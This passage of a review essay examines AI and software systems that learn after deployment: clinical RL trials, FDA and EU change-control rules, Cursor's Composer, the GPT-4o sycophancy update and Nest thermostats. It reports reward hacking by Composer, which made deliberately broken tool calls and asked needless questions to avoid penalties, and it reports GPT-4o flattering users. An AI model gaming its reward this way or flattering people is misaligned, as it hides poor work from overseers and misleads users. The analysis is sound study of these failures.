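Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, analysed data from 1,121 adults in StayWell, a 60-day text-messaging programme. One group received messages that an algorithm chose to raise their daily mood ratings, another received random messages, and the third received only questions about their mood. Across the three groups, depression symptoms fell by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%, with no significant difference between groups. A later exploratory analysis suggested that the algorithm helped people with milder symptoms.

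Judging by the message counts, the algorithm's choices looked much like random ones, which may be one reason for the result. There were seven categories, counting "no message". People in both groups received each category about eight times on average, and nobody received any category more than 18 times. If the algorithm had learned to favour one category for many people, some of them should have received it far more often. It may instead have learned when to send each category. A resampling test could have shown whether it had learned anything.

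StayWell also had a coding error that kept 97 people from receiving the algorithm's messages as intended, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. Monitoring is meant to catch such errors early. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

The other trial, PEARL, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users, of whom 7,711 entered the main analysis. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compared a learning algorithm with random nudges, with fixed rules based on a survey, and with no nudges. Its developers retrained the algorithm every week on all the data collected so far. The table shows how many more daily steps the learning group gained than each other group.

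| Compared with | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | No significant difference |
| Fixed rules | 238 | No significant difference |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptive approach outperformed fixed rules. It did after one month, but not at two months, which was the main comparison. More data ought to have widened its lead over no nudges, but that lead shrank, perhaps because people had tired of the messages.

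PEARL also shows why trials should be registered in advance. The researchers registered this one afterwards, so an outsider can't use the registry to confirm which comparison they had chosen as the main one. Their account of the algorithm is also inconsistent. They define $\varepsilon$ as the probability of choosing a nudge at random and set it to 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower value means more exploration. If the definition is right, most of the nudges in the learning group were random, but if the statement about exploration is right, most followed what the algorithm had learned. The trial's result means something quite different in each case, and a precise plan published in advance would have shown which is correct.

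More trials are planned. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, which will follow 150 cardiac patients for about 36 weeks each. Roughly half will have a learning algorithm, which will start learning only after a baseline period and a phase of randomised messages. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes the design of a trial that uses app notifications to reduce salt intake among people with high blood pressure, and presents its compromises between statistical complexity and computing requirements as a template.

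### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

A medical device may stay on the market for years, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Once the FDA authorises the changes in the plan, the manufacturer can make them without a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA first finalised its advice on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

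*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats. The intended modification might be to retrain the software every quarter on new recordings. The method might require each new version to detect at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a test set that the company never uses for training. The impact assessment might cover the risk that better results for most patients hide worse results for a small group.

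Under this plan, the company can't release an update that misses the 95% mark or start detecting a different disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still require a new submission. The FDA recommends stating in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that software updates may change how it performs. This warning is useful, but a doctor who reads it still won't know whether a recent update changed a particular patient's result.

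Such a plan suits periodic retraining better than continuous updating. A company that releases a new version every quarter has time to test it and can keep the old one for comparison. If a device changed after every patient, the tests would have to run automatically and quickly, and a fixed set of test recordings would gradually stop resembling the patients the device was learning from.

### The European rules and their new dates

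The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the law's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Article 15 addresses a risk specific to these systems, which is that biased outputs may influence later inputs. Providers must develop the systems to remove or reduce this risk as far as possible, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. The predictive policing example is one such loop. The US plan's three parts don't specifically mention this risk, although a good impact assessment would include it.

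Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. CMS, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date. Freshfields explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance would not have been ready by the original date of August 2026.

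There is no record yet of how the European rules work for systems that learn in use. The American guidance is in force, but it describes what a good plan should contain, which is not evidence that the plans catch bad updates.

### Changes the plan did not foresee

A written plan gives reviewers something to compare an update with. If the plan lists only recordings as inputs and a heartbeat detector starts using a patient's postcode, the update departs from the plan, whatever its effect on accuracy. Reviewers can't make this comparison for a commercial release without a public change plan. Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for much the same reason.

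Fixing the plan in advance prevents the system from learning some things that would help. The Oralytics algorithm had no data on the day of the week, so it couldn't learn that people brush differently at weekends. The HeartSteps algorithm had to send at least a fifth of its possible suggestions even to people who found them useless, because the researchers needed the comparison. The team could have dropped or redefined the unhelpful feature only in a later trial. A delay of a year or two is tolerable for a reminder to walk. But if a device has begun to miss a dangerous condition because hospitals changed their equipment, waiting for a new authorisation could do more harm than an unplanned update.

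Teams also fail to plan for some ordinary events. The MiWaves team had not planned for fraudulent participants, or for people whose records were empty because they had crossed time zones. They changed the software during the trial to deal with the fraud. They left most of the time-zone problem unfixed because it affected fewer than 3% of decisions, and excluded the affected data from the updates. The engineers had to make both judgements while the system was running, and both seem reasonable.

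## Commercial products that learn from their users

Before releasing a product, companies rarely publish a plan of what it may learn, so outsiders have to reconstruct its learning from company posts, press investigations and occasional field studies. These sources cover a coding assistant, a chatbot and a household thermostat in enough detail to compare them.

### A new coding model every five hours

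Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding assistant. It reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. As Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, the company trains it mainly in simulated sessions that copy the real product as closely as possible. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving it instructions is not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe how Cursor therefore also trains the model on its customers' reactions. Each cycle has five steps:

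1. Collect billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Convert the customers' reactions, which usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit, into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's weights.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including one built from the Cursor engineers' own coding sessions.
5. Release it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. The post describes no message telling customers what a new checkpoint has learned, so they notice an update only through the assistant's behaviour.

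### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer acts through tool calls, which are written commands such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded cases with broken calls from the training data. Composer then began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training can produce this trick without any planning by the model, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" how to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Composer succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, and that a success earns +1 and a failure −1. A genuine attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls never enter the training data, so no training step makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of the model's options add up to 1, broken calls become more common as genuine attempts become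 rarer. On easy tasks, genuine attempts earn a positive reward on average, so the habit doesn't develop.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a genuine attempt that earns −0.4 is again the better choice.

The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the customer keeps it and −1 otherwise. A risky edit with a 40% chance of success then scores −0.2 on average, while a question scores 0, so Composer does better by asking even when the request is clear. The habit is hard to spot in a single conversation, because a clarifying question is often the right response. Cursor's staff caught it through monitoring, and report that the rate of edits falls steeply if nobody intervenes.

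In this simple version, the fall would stop once only safe edits remained, since those earn more reward than a question. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer's incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward that they don't describe. They changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour but don't explain how, so an outsider can follow the logic of the first repair but not the second.

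They also argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. That seems too optimistic. A reward hack becomes a bug report only if somebody is monitoring the right metric. The broken calls weren't penalized because the training data left out the cases where customers would have been annoyed, and a polite question may not annoy anyone enough to register as a complaint.

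### What Cursor's gains measure

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, although Cursor probably has enough traffic to detect differences of 2% or 3%. A bigger worry is that the model could improve the first measure by avoiding risky edits. Suppose customers keep 54 of 60 easy edits and 20 of 40 risky ones, or 74% overall. If the model asks a question instead of attempting each risky edit, customers keep 54 of 60, or 90%, even though the model hasn't become any better at writing code. Whether this could happen depends on whether Cursor divides by the number of edits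 or the number of requests, and Jackson and colleagues don't specify which.

These claims all come from Cursor, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the gains, the diagnoses or the fixes. The technical report describes similar problems in simulated training, where Composer began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, which might catch needless questions before release.

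The two accounts of reward hacking explain the update by identifying the faulty rule, but not the conversations that led to the behavior. An engineer mostly needs to know the rule, because removing a few conversations from billions of tokens would leave the incentive in place.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with many reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model, added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.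 Sycophancy is trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Harmless changes can combine to do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
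|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two separate changes each shift the weight by 0.2, training still favours frankness when either change is tested alone, but it favours flattery when both are in place.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that people in this test were also more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. But the A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that people like.

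The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If they are right, the company had an accurate warning about the change and overruled it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

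Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

Some flattery remained after the rollback. The restored version, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If engineers had compared HH only with the March version, they would have missed any flattery the two shared.

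### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

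OpenAI has published evidence of progress on some of these promises. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. That August, it released GPT-5, which it trained with a sycophancy score as one of the rewards. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scores 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

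The figures from real traffic are more useful because users wrote those prompts themselves. But if OpenAI used the same kind of scorer for training and measurement, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery the scorer detects, and the system card doesn't rule this out.

Smaller updates now get safety evaluations too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with its replacement of 3 October, using new test sets that include one for emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports further evaluations in 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. These documents show that the company tests more than it used to, but they come from OpenAI and don't show whether the new process would have stopped HH.

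### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI explained one update in unusual detail after its model developed a harmless habit. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar. When OpenAI investigated, a safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to check the words "goblin" and "gremlin" as well. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

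The cause remained unclear until after GPT-5.4, when staff found that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word's rate per response was about 78 times higher with this setting than elsewhere.

The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This explained the habit under the Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins had also spread to ordinary conversations. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The investigators concluded that the style had transferred, and that later training on the model's own answers may have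 reinforced it.

The comparison held the task constant, so it is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence for transfer is weaker, because some other change could have raised both rates. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward would have tested for transfer directly. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff testing that model saw goblins again and had to add an instruction against them.

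This account comes closest to a complete update explanation of any in this section. It covers what changed, which reward was responsible, how behaviour differed and why the designers didn't want it. But the explanation took several months, even though it concerned a word that a computer can count. A slight increase in how often the model agrees with people's guesses about their health would be much harder to find.

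### Release notes as explanations

Most people learn about changes to ChatGPT from its behaviour or the release notes. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". They described the model as more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users couldn't have learned from the notes that the company had started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, or that some testers had doubts.

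Part of the difficulty is technical. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that it would like to describe exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that doing so was still a research problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* quotes the company calling its model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". Model diffing might help by suggesting what to test before release, although it has worked best on much narrower changes than these.

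After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its release notes have become more specific about style. In a March 2026 note, OpenAI reported fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" at the end of answers, a claim any user can check.

Limitations appear less reliably in the notes. A June 2025 note about voice mode warned of lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds, but the 2026 notes on updates to the default "Instant" models describe improvements and list no known behavioural faults. Announcements can also be late. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long one model thinks before answering, and mistakenly reduced the extended thinking setting too. The notes first mention either change on 4 February, when the company restored the extended setting.

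Even the better notes mostly cover only two of the four questions in an update explanation: what changed and how behaviour will differ. They seldom identify the data or reward behind a change, which an outside auditor would need to know even if a user may not.

### What residents thought their thermostat had learned

Household thermostats are an older example, with better evidence of what users believed. The Nest went on sale in the United States in October 2011. Unlike Composer and GPT-4o, each Nest learned in the home where people used it. It built a heating and cooling schedule from residents' temperature changes and kept revising the schedule as they made more. A motion sensor could also switch it to an energy-saving "away" mode after about two hours without movement.

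Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households in 2012. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. Residents could see and edit the learned schedule on a phone or computer, along with a history of when the system had run, but the device didn't explain any of its changes. They came up with their own theories:

| What happened | What the resident thought | What he did |
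|---|---|---|
| The Nest stopped learning after he deleted some temporary settings | It was probably his own fault | Entered the schedule by hand |
| Away mode rarely came on | The family had told the device too often that they were home | Months later, decided that it was in a bad spot for detecting movement |
| Away mode came on while he was at home, and the house grew hot | The device might misjudge again | Turned the mode off, but still walked past the sensor every hour for six hours |

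Another resident turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter during a visit, and the Nest treated this as a preference for every day. The device recorded the change correctly but could not distinguish a guest's visit from a new routine, and the resident had no simple way to indicate which it was. In February 2012 he told the researchers that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

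Other users adapted to the Nest. One man erased a chaotic schedule and then made at most three changes a day, so that the device would have less to learn. Several checked the schedule regularly and deleted entries they didn't want. Yang and Newman write that more than half of the 23 participants thought the device remembered their settings well enough, but they list only nine who thought so, and eight others who thought the learning worked badly.

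Many residents had bought the Nest to save energy, and its learning conflicted most with this goal. They often changed the temperature for comfort, so the learned schedule repeated those settings. In four of the ten diary households, the away mode sometimes failed to come on, wasting energy in an empty house. The study had no comparison homes, so it couldn't measure overall savings. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a later pilot in Washington State, where metering showed significant savings in the average home but wide variation between homes. Residents therefore had reason to be uncertain about their own bills, even if the device saved energy on average.

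Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an exception, so the device ignores a change made for a guest. They concede that people may not recognise an exception when they make the change. They also recommend short explanations during ordinary use, because residents rarely tried to understand the learning until something went wrong. A message such as "I'll use 68 degrees every evening from now on" would have alerted the guest's father before the next day.

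The sample was small, affluent and technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men. The manufacturer hadn't published the algorithm, so Yang and Newman could record what residents believed but often couldn't tell whether it was right. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) followed up by comparing people's experiences with the Nest and with conventional thermostats. No similar diary study seems to exist for recent coding assistants or chatbots that learn from their users.

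### Who noticed, and what nobody was looking for

| | Composer | GPT-4o | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Customers' reactions to its work | User ratings, among other rewards | Residents' temperature changes |
| What users could see | The assistant's behaviour | The chatbot's behaviour and a short release note | The learned schedule and a history of energy use |
| Mismatch with the intended goal | Avoiding penalties instead of doing the work | Pleasing people instead of helping them | Repeating one-off changes and wasting energy |
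| Who noticed | The company's staff | Some testers before release, many users afterwards | Residents |

The three cases show that these failures happen in ordinary use, sometimes after a product has passed its maker's tests. The cases also involve situations that experimenters might not think to plant in a test, such as a new reward that does harm only alongside other changes, or a daughter's visit that looks like a routine.

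These cases don't show how common such failures are. Cursor chose which of its reward hacks to publish, and OpenAI had to explain HH because so many people had noticed it. Other changes may have gone unseen because nobody was looking for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before and during the spring of 2025, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress. The two journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Their reporting doesn't establish how many of these crises any particular update contributed to, or how many more there were.

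These cases also cannot show whether better explanations would have prevented the harm. A resident who knew why his Nest had stopped learning might have fixed it instead of blaming himself. Some testers at OpenAI had already sensed the problem, but the company released the update because its other measurements looked good. A more precise description of the problem might have changed that decision, or managers might have released the update anyway. A company could test whether explanations help by giving them to only some of its release reviewers, then comparing which harmful updates each group approves.
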